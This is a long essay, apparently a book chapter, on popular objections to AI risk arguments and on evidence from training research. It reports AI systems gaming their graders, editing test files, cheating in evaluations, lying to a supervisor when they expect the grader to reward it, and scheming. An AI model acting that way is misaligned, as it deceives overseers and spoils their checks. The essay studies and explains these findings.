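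Objections that superintelligence was far off were often mixed up with objections that other problems mattered more. Some readers said that climate change was already happening, or that automation was about to take people's jobs. Someone could think this and still expect superintelligence within thirty years, so showing that it might arrive sooner would not necessarily change their mind.

### Where the objections came from

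Readers cited published critics most often on the pace of progress. In the thread on Urban, one reader quoted an interview with Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who said that the beginning of an S-shaped curve looks a lot like an exponential curve. Another reproduced a piece by the comics writer Warren Ellis comparing belief in the singularity to a religion. Others recommended the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Jaron Lanier.

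It is harder to tell whether readers borrowed an objection when they name no source. Evans (2015) argued in *The Great AI Swindle* that humanity faced many more pressing and more probable risks this century. MetaFilter members were making the same point in September 2014, so they did not get it from that essay. The complaint about Turry by the member From Bklyn also seems original, since Urban had published the story less than three weeks earlier. koeselitz named no source for the argument about awareness, but another member recognised it as essentially the Chinese Room, a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Readers can reach an old objection by themselves or half remember it from somewhere.

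### Readers who accepted the danger

Some commenters understood and accepted the logic of the paperclip maximizer, but thought Bostrom should worry about existing institutions and economic systems instead of AI. A MetaFilter member called aubilenon wrote in 2014 that we are already surrounded by amoral, intelligent entities that maximise goals only loosely related to human well-being, namely corporations, political parties and the National Security Agency. Several others said much the same about capitalism or the financial system.

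A few readers expected disaster and joked about it. In the same thread, a member called MeanwhileBackAtTheRanch noted that the American military was funding AI research, predicted that the machines would kill everyone sooner or later, and added, "The good news is, we're mostly horrible and deserve it."

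## Does a computer only do what it is programmed to do?

In 2014, serif reassured other MetaFilter users that chess software was only designed to play chess. Ada Lovelace had made the same objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. To prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote that the engine could not come up with anything new by itself, but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform."

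People have used that sentence to support two different claims. The first is that a machine has no aims beyond those that people give it. The second is that people can tell in advance what a machine will do because they wrote its instructions. A pocket calculator has no aims of its own, yet the person pressing the keys doesn't know the answer beforehand. Lovelace understood this, and pointed out in the same notes that the engine could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations.

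### Turing, Wiener and the draughts program

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) named "Lady Lovelace's objection" and replied mainly to the claim about foresight. He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to reply that any surprise came from a creative act in his own mind and was no credit to the machine. His better point was that philosophers and mathematicians tend to assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, nobody would need to run a program to find out its result.

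Turing also described a small program he had set up on the Manchester computer, which answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to predict its next answer by studying the earlier ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Turing knew the program's rules and could have worked out the answer by hand.

Turing's suggestion for building an intelligent machine weakened the objection more. He proposed to write a simple "child machine" and teach it, partly through rewards, which made it more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments, which made it less likely. The machine's teacher, he wrote, would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Turing also explained how a computer that follows fixed rules could learn new ones. The fixed rules describe how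 to learn, he argued, while the rules that change are more modest and temporary. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws come and go.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener complained that the "man in the street" believed nothing could come out of a machine that nobody had put into it, and that machines must therefore always remain under human control. Wiener cited working programs that played draughts (checkers). These used past games to adjust how much weight they gave to features of a position, such as the number of pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them. Wiener added that even if people can in principle understand everything a machine does, they may only manage it long after the machine has finished.

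Arthur Samuel, who had written the best-known draughts program at IBM, published a reply that September. In the central passage, reprinted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that whatever intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or else "subsidiary intentions derived from these". Samuel's program could outplay him, so he can hardly have meant that he could foresee its moves. He was defending the claim about a machine's aims, and he may not have noticed how much he conceded by allowing for subsidiary intentions. In Bostrom's argument, the danger comes from subsidiary intentions, such as staying switched on, that a machine derives from a goal someone gave it.

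The public mostly heard Samuel's side. Burck told Fortune readers in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?* (1964) that people had to tell a computer both what to do and how to do it, with rules "in minute and comprehensive detail". This accurately described nearly all the software that most people used over the next fifty years.

### Obedience as the danger

The usual reply in 2014 and 2015 was that a machine does have only the aims people give it, and that this is the problem, because a machine that does exactly what someone asked is dangerous if they asked for the wrong thing. Wiener had already made this argument with the example of a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because it makes more bottles than anyone will buy.

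Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the Independent op-ed, gave the most exact version in November 2014, in an online debate that the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had started with *The Myth Of AI*. Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that if a system is optimising something that depends on *n* variables, but its objective mentions only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. For example, a machine might run a factory with the single objective of raising output. Pollution of the nearby river is not in the objective, so the machine gives it no weight. If doubling the pollution raises output by one bottle a year, the best action under that objective is to double it, and then look for a way to double it again. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

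Russell also made Bostrom's point about survival and resources as sub-goals in the same statement, which is reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*.

Popular writers conveyed the reply through stories. Boing Boing's *The (real) hard problem of AI* (2015) reported a lecture by Russell and reminded readers why the third wish to a genie is always to undo the first two. The Future of Life Institute imagined a household robot that cooks the cat when its owner asks for a high-protein dinner but has forgotten to buy meat.

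None of this did much to persuade readers who had ordinary software in mind. When a spreadsheet contains the wrong formula, it shows the wrong total, and someone notices and corrects it. The spreadsheet does not look for ways to protect the formula. Sceptical readers doubted the fables' assumption that a machine could already find means nobody had listed. On Slate Star Codex in 2016, a commenter called Loquat could not see how a paperclip program would ever learn to manipulate people. Another commenter replied that the whole point of building such a machine would be its ability to think creatively across many fields. Loquat answered that people would surely use a machine with so broad an education for more than one task, so it would have other goals besides paperclips. A third commenter replied that extra goals would help only if some of them protected people. They were arguing about the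 design of a machine that did not exist, so nobody could point to an example that would settle the argument.

The word "programmed" made the misunderstanding worse. According to Knowledge at Wharton, Urban told an audience that the danger came from unintended consequences of poor programming. To most people who use computers, poor programming means bugs, which are annoying but fixable.

His story about Turry had the same weakness. In the Wait But Why version, Turry learns handwriting by photographing each note it writes, comparing the photograph with thousands of handwriting samples and receiving a rating of GOOD or BAD. Engineers train real systems in roughly this way. But Turry's goal, which leads it to kill everyone, is a sentence that the engineers programmed in at the start, so a reader could reasonably think that a more careful engineer would have written a better sentence.

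### What deep learning changed

The traditional way to write a program that filters junk email is to give it rules, such as binning any message that contains the words "free money". If the program bins a message from the reader's bank, the programmer can find the rule responsible and change it.

The other way is to collect many messages that people have already labelled as junk or not junk, and to write a program that turns each message into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, and adds up the results to get a score. The weights are more or less random at first, so the scores are useless. Training adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels. Nobody writes a rule about free money, so if the finished filter counts those words as a sign of junk, it is because doing so made the scores match the labels more closely.

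One training step for a model with a single weight is simple enough to do by hand. The model predicts by multiplying the input by the weight. In this example, the weight is 0.5, the input is 2, and the correct answer (the target) is 3.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.5 × 2 | 1 |
| Squared error | (1 − 3)² | 4 |
| Gradient | 2 × 2 × (1 − 3) | −8 |
| New weight | 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) | 0.9 |
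| New prediction | 0.9 × 2 | 1.8 |

The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as the weight increases. Here it is negative, so a larger weight means a smaller error. The program multiplies the gradient by a small number called the learning rate (here 0.05) and subtracts the result from the weight. The prediction moves from 1 to 1.8, and the squared error falls from 4 to 1.44. Another step brings the prediction to 2.28. After enough steps the weight settles very close to 1.5, which gives the right answer, although nobody typed 1.5 into the program.

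With one weight, anyone can see that the answer must be 3 divided by 2. A large language model has billions of weights or more, and is first trained to predict the next words in an enormous collection of text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Turing proposed something close to this, and described learning as a search for "a form of behaviour which will satisfy the teacher".

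Programmers still write the training procedure, choose the data and tasks, and decide what the grader rewards. But the search finds the behaviour, and the result is a very long list of numbers with no line that specifies what the system will do or why. Some people in the comment threads knew this. On Slate Star Codex, Peter, who worked in machine learning, explained that specialists used to write elaborate software to prepare data for a general-purpose learning program. Some now worried that their skills would lose value because deep learning did much of this work by itself. Peter added that AlphaGo still contained a little hand-coded knowledge of Go. In *Stephen Hawking's dire warnings*, another reader wrote that no one can point to the line of code that makes a neural network's decision.

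### When training produces something else

If behaviour comes from a search for high scores, it matters a lot whether the score measures what people want. In December 2016, OpenAI researchers described an early case in which it didn't. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20 per cent more than human players. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that a system satisfies its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose, as Wiener's bottle factory would on a larger scale.

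Training can also go wrong when the score is right. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that researchers rewarded for collecting a coin. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Nobody could have told the difference during training. The fables about genies do not cover this case, because the designers asked for the right thing and got something else.

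Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether something similar happens to language models in reinforcement learning. A model might learn to do what its developers and users want, or it might learn to do whatever the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want, so the researchers had to make models believe that the grader rewarded something else.

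The researchers could not put the grader's and users' preferences in the instructions, because a capable model may treat that as a sign of a test. Instead, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers. One copy learned that the grader rewards one programming style and that users prefer the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how an AI system behaved, so the models had no example to imitate. Both copies then did programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style it had learned the grader liked, the grader's supposed preference influenced the model more than the users' did.

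The researchers applied this method at four stages of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, in versions without safety training. They also tested conflicts between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, and between the grader and a fictional European law, included as a comparison because a model has little reason to favor it. On average over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was only between users, leadership and the law.

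Programming style is harmless, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports how often the model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believed that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Believed the reverse |
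|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Whether the late model was honest depended largely on what it expected to score well, even when it believed that the company's leaders wanted the opposite. The pattern held in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator. In a sillier example from the paper, which the researchers admit they picked for effect, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the late model answered 4.

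The versions of o3 tested had no safety training and worked mostly on short programming tasks, so the 87 per cent rate of lying can't be assumed to hold for the o3 that OpenAI released to the public. All the evidence about change over time comes from one training run. As a side effect, both sets of invented documents made promise-breaking less common in the early model, probably because they all drew attention to honesty. The gap between the two columns is therefore more informative than either figure alone.

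Results from two other models support the idea that reinforcement learning can cause this. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained both models on programming tasks and rewarded any solution that passed a set of automatic checks. Both learned to edit the files containing the checks. Højmark and colleagues measured how far beliefs about the grader shifted one feature of the models' programming style. The average shift was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in a version without this training, and 15 in the other, compared with 2. The invented documents didn't mention editing checks, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

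Finished models cheat too. Højmark and colleagues cite a June 2026 evaluation in which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to extract information about the tests it would face. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. Developers no longer treat unintended aims as far-fetched. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) said that scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, is to be expected when training forces a model to trade off competing objectives. OpenAI and Apollo had found behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of several companies' models.

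### What the critics get right

Samuel could still reply that people caused all of this. They chose the points in the boat race, and Redwood's researchers chose to reward solutions without checking how the models had reached them. One participant in *Stephen Hawking's dire warnings* said of machine learning that "all of the base reasoning comes from a human", because people decide what the system searches through and what counts as success. That overstates how much reasoning people put in, but they do make those decisions. People still make this objection in 2026, and it is useful because a company that trains and sells a system should not be able to excuse the result by saying that the AI decided.

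However, people can be responsible for outcomes they did not control. Someone who lights a campfire in a dry forest is responsible for the damage if the fire spreads, even though they did not choose which trees would burn.

Developers can often correct bad behaviour with more training, and the critics might compare this to programmers fixing bugs. The late o3 model's 9 per cent shows how strongly it responded to a belief that honesty would benefit it. But a programmer who fixes a bug changes the faulty line and can see that the fault has gone. More training changes the behaviour that the grader can detect, so a model that has only learned what the grader checks for will score as high as one that has become honest.

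Turing had good arguments against the claim that programmers can foresee what a computer will do, even when they still wrote every rule. The claim is much less plausible for systems whose behaviour comes out of a search through billions of numbers. People can still foresee some things in general terms. For example, Højmark and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to encourage reward-seeking before they measured it. But nobody can read a trained model's weights and list what it will do in a new situation.

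Whether a machine has only the aims people give it depends on what "give" means. If it means that the machine's aims result from what people did, the claim holds in every case here, since each goes back to somebody's choice of score, data or instructions. If it means that the machine has only the aims its makers intended, the late o3 model is a counterexample, because it put the grader's supposed wishes ahead of those of the company that trained it. Readers who found the objection reassuring needed the claim to be true in this second sense. The counterexample does not show that unintended aims lead to catastrophe, which also depends on how capable the machine is, whether it would act on its understanding of what people meant, and whether they could stop it.

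## Would a very intelligent machine pursue a stupid or cruel goal?

Even if training leaves a machine with aims nobody intended, a clever enough machine might notice the mistake and correct it. A reader called From Bklyn expected this of Turry, Urban's fictional handwriting machine, and thought it should have understood why people built it. Other readers expected an intelligent machine to have good morals too, or at least to be willing to listen to reason.

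Lyle Cantor wrote one of the four essays on AI risk that Slate Star Codex tested on its readers in 2016. In a comment under *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Alexander, 2016), he called the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, "the major obstacle" to persuading people. He had assumed that most readers would expect a paperclip machine to see that its goal was stupid, and wrote the essay to answer them. One reader, Rebecca Friedman, felt patronised and gave up at that point because she had never supposed that an AI would think like a person.

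The blog's readers seem to have found other steps harder to believe. Before reading an essay, they rated the likelihood that a superintelligent AI would turn hostile at 6.4 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.7 for human-level AI arriving before 2100. But about 60 per cent of them already knew the debate fairly well, so Cantor may still have been right about newcomers.

### Bostrom's case

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, "orthogonal" (at right angles) to each other, and claimed that a machine could exist at almost every point on it. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

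Intelligence in his sense, skill at achieving goals, works the same way whatever the goal is. For example, a chess program searches for the moves that lead to the highest score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search finds the best ways to lose. The program now has a ridiculous goal, but it still looks just as far ahead.

Bostrom thought we find it hard to accept that a very intelligent machine could have a stupid or cruel goal, because we have met so few kinds of mind. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains would look nearly identical side by side. A machine might have none of the features they shared.

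In the Slate Star Codex thread where PGD had doubted that a superintelligent machine could care only about paperclips, one commenter pointed out that such a machine would not look single-minded. To get the most paperclips, it would work on manufacturing, commerce, psychology and politics. Peter, the machine-learning specialist, compared this to chess, where beginners go straight for checkmate and better players strengthen their position first. PGD found this helpful, but still doubted that anyone would need a superintelligence to run a paperclip factory.

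The thesis is only about what is possible, so a reader could accept it and still think that the machines people actually build will be decent. Bostrom warned in a footnote that engineers might find it very hard to give a superintelligence a goal of their choice, even if they knew how to make it intelligent.

### Could reason alone make a machine good?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone wants. On that view, a machine that understands physics better than any physicist should also understand morality better than any moral philosopher. It would discover that suffering matters and paperclips do not, and would change its goals accordingly.

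Intelligence would protect people from a machine with a cruel goal only if there are moral facts, a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover them, and knowing them would motivate it strongly enough to override the goal it already has. Bostrom can grant that there are moral facts and reject the rest. David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could know every moral truth and keep pursuing its original goal. Many philosophers disagree with Hume, so Bostrom did not rely on him. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a machine might never form those beliefs, or might have a stronger desire for something else.

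Bostrom also discussed the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, and a realist can argue that an enormously intelligent mind would recognize that it is, and that a goal of making paperclips is irrational too. Bostrom replied that the man might lack some part of full rationality and still be an excellent planner, which is the ability that would make a machine dangerous.

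A realist can doubt that these parts are separable, because good scientists notice when a distinction is arbitrary, and the same habit ought to make someone suspicious of an exception for Tuesdays. But noticing that a preference is arbitrary often doesn't weaken it. Many football supporters know they would love another club if they had grown up in a different town, and they still support their own.

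Immanuel Kant offered a different route from reason to morality, arguing that rational agents must act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. A machine that lies to get resources depends on people trusting what they hear, and that trust would not survive if everyone lied whenever lying helped them. A Kantian can therefore accuse the machine of a kind of inconsistency. But this holds only if the machine has to approve of its principle as a rule for everyone, and a paperclip maximizer has no obvious need to approve of anything. Kantians argue that every agent who acts for reasons is committed to approving of its principles in this way, though other philosophers dispute their arguments.

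Even if the Kantians are right that the machine would be irrational in Kant's demanding sense, it would be no less capable. Kant himself did not think cleverness made people good. In the opening pages of his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he wrote that intelligence can do great harm in someone without a good will, and that cool-headedness makes a scoundrel far more dangerous.

Readers who hoped that a superintelligence would discover the true morality also assumed that following it would be good for humans. But if only the total amount of pleasure matters, a machine that acted morally might replace humanity with computers running pleasant experiences.

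### Loosemore's incoherent machine

The usual answer to From Bklyn was that a superintelligence would know exactly what people had meant but would not care. A con artist similarly has to understand what a victim wants, often better than the victim's friends do, and uses that understanding to rob the victim.

Richard Loosemore argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that this answer describes an impossible machine. One example he criticised was an AI that is told to maximise human pleasure and puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Another, from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces as a sign of happiness and then fills the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already objected that this machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell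 a smiley from a human face.

Loosemore turned that complaint into an argument. Any very intelligent machine must know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to stop searching before it has considered everything. In the stories, its engineers tell it that the drip plan is such an error, and it ignores them. It must therefore treat this conclusion as beyond doubt while knowing that its conclusions are often wrong, a combination that Loosemore named the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In an online discussion of the paper, Loosemore added that a machine with this defect would have made similar mistakes throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

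He even expected such a machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. In the version he posted online, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he more cautiously wrote "(probably) safer".

One critic replied that Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser did not believe in the doctrine. Loosemore answered that Steve Omohundro, whose paper he had also attacked, had accepted in conversation that the doctrine was implicit in the machines they were all discussing.

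Whether the argument works depends on the machine's goal. If engineers tell the machine to make people happy and leave it to learn what happiness is, the drip plan rests on a belief about happiness. The engineers' protest is good evidence that this belief is false, so Loosemore is right that an intelligent machine should listen. If the goal is instead to raise the level of dopamine in human brains, the machine learns from the protest that its engineers wanted something else. It can agree with everything they say and still carry out the plan without contradiction, because it was not mistaken about dopamine and its goal is not a claim that could turn out to be false.

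The designers of the boat-racing program made it pursue points because points are easier to count than good racing is to measure. Their choice answers an objection Loosemore might raise, that nobody sensible would build a machine to chase a measurement. The stories he attacked are still slightly misleading, because they state the goal in an ordinary word such as "happiness", which is open to interpretation, and then describe the machine as if it had only a number to maximise.

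Loosemore also objected that the stories assumed a machine that stores its goals as explicit statements and calculates how well each possible future satisfies them. Nobody had ever built a machine like that with anything near human abilities. He preferred designs in which very many small elements adjust to one another until they settle on an answer that roughly satisfies all of them, so that no single statement controls everything. He cited human beings, of whom there were about seven billion, as working examples. Today's neural networks are much closer to this design than to the one the stories assumed, and he was right to expect that such systems would interpret instructions less literally.

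### What language models picked up from text

Keeping track of what writers want and consider fair helps a language model in training predict how a quarrel or a letter of complaint continues. Models therefore learned a great deal about human intentions and moral language before anyone gave them a goal to pursue. Bostrom had written in 2012 that an AI that counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This looks doubtful for the general-purpose systems that engineers later built, because they picked up human attitudes from their training text.

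Developers then train the model on people's preferences. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that 73 per cent will prefer A. Once the predictions match people's choices well enough, the reward model can grade answers during reinforcement learning.

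Developers can also train a model using written principles. In a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles in plain English, then trains on the improved versions. A model also takes over some of the work of comparing answers, using the same list. None of this would have worked with the software of 2014, which could not interpret a sentence such as "choose the less harmful answer".

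Matthew Barnett (2023) thought these successes counted against the older warnings. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he distinguished two problems that MIRI had expected to be hard: describing what people value in a form a machine could use, and making the machine pursue it. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, usually gave sensible answers to moral questions and did what its users meant. Developers could therefore ask it whether an outcome was good or bad and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Barnett concluded that the first problem was well on the way to being solved, and that MIRI should become somewhat more optimistic.

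Barnett's best evidence about MIRI's earlier views was a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, one of its researchers. Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called it a "pretty realistic" fictional portrayal of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future systems to fail dramatically at a task like that.

MIRI's researchers replied that Barnett had misread them, because they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values. Soares wrote that "the hard bit is in making it care". They could point to a 2017 research agenda, which noted that people know why natural selection made sex pleasurable and still see nothing wrong with contraception. Barnett answered that he had never accused them of expecting a machine that didn't understand human values. His point was that GPT-4 would answer questions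 about those values, whereas a machine that understood them but lied or said nothing would not help anyone trying to write them down.

Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science. In 2010 Yudkowsky had praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". If that had been true, a machine able to explain human values would have arrived too late to help make AI safe. The remark was badly wrong, and I think that mistake explains more of the disagreement than anybody's exact words in 2007 or 2017.

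Barnett is right that one of the two problems became much easier. GPT-4's judgements are sensible about the outcomes people normally ask about, but that does not automatically make them a good target for a powerful system to optimise. If such a system searched for the outcome GPT-4 would rate most highly, it might well find one that GPT-4 rated highly by mistake, much as the boat-racing program found the lagoon.

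There is also some reason to hope that machines can be made to care. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that a machine can know what honesty means without wanting to be honest, but argues that a system which learns such concepts early is more likely to develop motives built around them. This weakens the comparison with contraception. Natural selection had to work through lust and hunger because our ancestors had no concept of a gene and so could not want to spread their genes, but developers can train a model that already knows what honesty is.

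### Models that understand the task and cheat

Reward hacking is another name for specification gaming. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) measured it in coding tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated in this way, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported the highest and lowest rates.

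| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, but the gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. We can't tell from these figures whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file another team was still using, which could have been simple carelessness.

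*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) provides better evidence about whether models know they are cheating. It comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Researchers gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack, and every model they analysed tried to cheat at least some of the time. In some cases a model's written reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action. When asked afterwards, though, models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and AISI says some may have misunderstood the rules.

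In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested how far clearer rules would reduce cheating, using 22 models and 23 hacking exercises. Without a warning, the rate of cheating was 33.0 per cent. With a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure, it fell by about three quarters, to 8.5 per cent. This is what one would expect if models often cheat because nobody has told them plainly not to. The threat may also have worked because cheating would now lead to failure. Eight models still cheated under the strictest instructions, and misunderstanding the rules is a poor explanation for their behaviour.

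*When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure* tested four models on a sorting task. When the task was made impossible, the agents often cheated even though their instructions forbade it, and often admitted that they were being dishonest to avoid failure. The o3 model behaved similarly when it broke its promises.

Behaviour can also change greatly while understanding presumably stays the same. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with over 20,000 agents based on six models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When they moved to a new problem, without teammates' work to copy, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. Seeing a cheat succeed may have taught them what was acceptable in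 that setting, but agents firmly committed to honest work would not have changed their behaviour so easily.

From Bklyn was right that machines clever enough to be useful understand what people mean, and most of the time they act on it. The conclusion that this understanding guarantees good behaviour is wrong, because some working systems now recognise that an approach is dishonest and take it anyway.

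There is also little evidence that morals improve with intelligence. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less, and attributed the differences between models largely to how developers had trained them. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's tests, but developers have been trying to train models not to cheat, so the improvement may not be due to greater intelligence at all.

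These models used bad methods, such as cheating on a test, to reach goals that people had set them. Nothing in the tests suggests a final goal as alien as Turry's or as turning the world into paperclips. It is still unknown whether the values that models absorb from human writing would survive in a machine far more intelligent than people, and no experiment on a weaker machine can settle that question.

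## Does it matter whether the machine is aware?

Some models have produced written reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, and then taken the action. This raises the question of whether anything in the machine was aware of doing so. Readers in 2014 and 2015 thought awareness mattered a great deal. On MetaFilter, koeselitz argued that a computer could never be aware and so could not really think. ValeT, on the electronics hobbyists' board, expected a machine to think of its own survival as soon as it became aware. Published writers were divided in much the same way.

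### No feelings, no motive

The philosopher John Searle, famous for his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, reviewed Bostrom's book in The New York Review of Books in October 2014. In the thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to hand back sensible answers without understanding a word. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, so no program could by itself give a machine understanding or consciousness.

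In his 2014 review, John Searle distinguished facts that hold whatever anyone thinks from facts that hold only because people interpret something in a certain way. Someone in pain is in pain whatever others think. But when a machine adds 2 and 2, the 4 it produces means nothing until a person reads it as a number. COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)* summarises the addition example.

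Searle granted that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious if it only flies planes or wins at chess. But if the worry is a malicious superintelligence, he argued, the malice has to be real, and "without consciousness, there is no possibility of its being real." In his view, a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but the robots could not set out to do it themselves, because they have no beliefs or desires.

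Some readers from outside AI research found Searle's argument convincing. Levine wrote in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* that the most powerful computer in the world does not know, care or want anything, any more than a table knows that it is holding up a computer. A software engineer in Silicon Valley agreed in *What A Computer Can't Know, Its Owner Does* (2014) that machines can never want to destroy humanity, but complained that Searle had forgotten that "mistakes happen".

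The psychologist Steven Pinker was calm for a different reason. The website Edge had asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In his reply, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) accepted the idea that a physical machine could reason but objected to the assumption that it would want power. He argued that intelligence is the ability to find new means to an end, and that the end has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." In an earlier comment on Edge, he had traced the megalomania of human despots to the natural selection that shaped human brains, and saw no reason for a computer to develop the same trait.

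Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, used both arguments in 2017. In *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, Torres (2017) quotes him asking what it would mean to program an emotion into a computer. Shermer also borrowed the science writer Michael Chorost's claim that an AI without feelings will be "unable to want to do anything at all".

### The machine that wakes up

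Other people also linked the danger of AI to awareness but, unlike Searle, took the danger seriously. Hillis (2015), *I Think, Therefore AI*, answered the same Edge question with "Machines that think will think for themselves", and expected them to be ambitious and hungry for power. Rolf Dobelli's answer appeared in the book of the responses, Brockman (2015), *What to Think About Machines That Think*, under the title "Self-aware AI? Not in 1,000 years!" That title is reassuring only if AI would have to be self-aware to be dangerous.

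In MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), Rob Bensinger thought that more advanced AI need not be more like a person, any more than a jet is like a bird. He was rejecting the first step in the story behind this fear, in which AI becomes more human-like as it becomes more intelligent, until it acquires pride, resentment or greed, or perhaps suddenly free will, and rebels.

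It is also unclear why becoming conscious would change a machine's goals. A conscious paperclip maximizer might enjoy making paperclips. To reject its programming, the machine would need a reason to prefer another goal, and that reason would have to come from something it already cared about. Similarly, teenagers who abandon their parents' religion usually do so because of other things they value, such as honesty or their friends, and earlier influences shaped those values too.

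### Wanting without feeling

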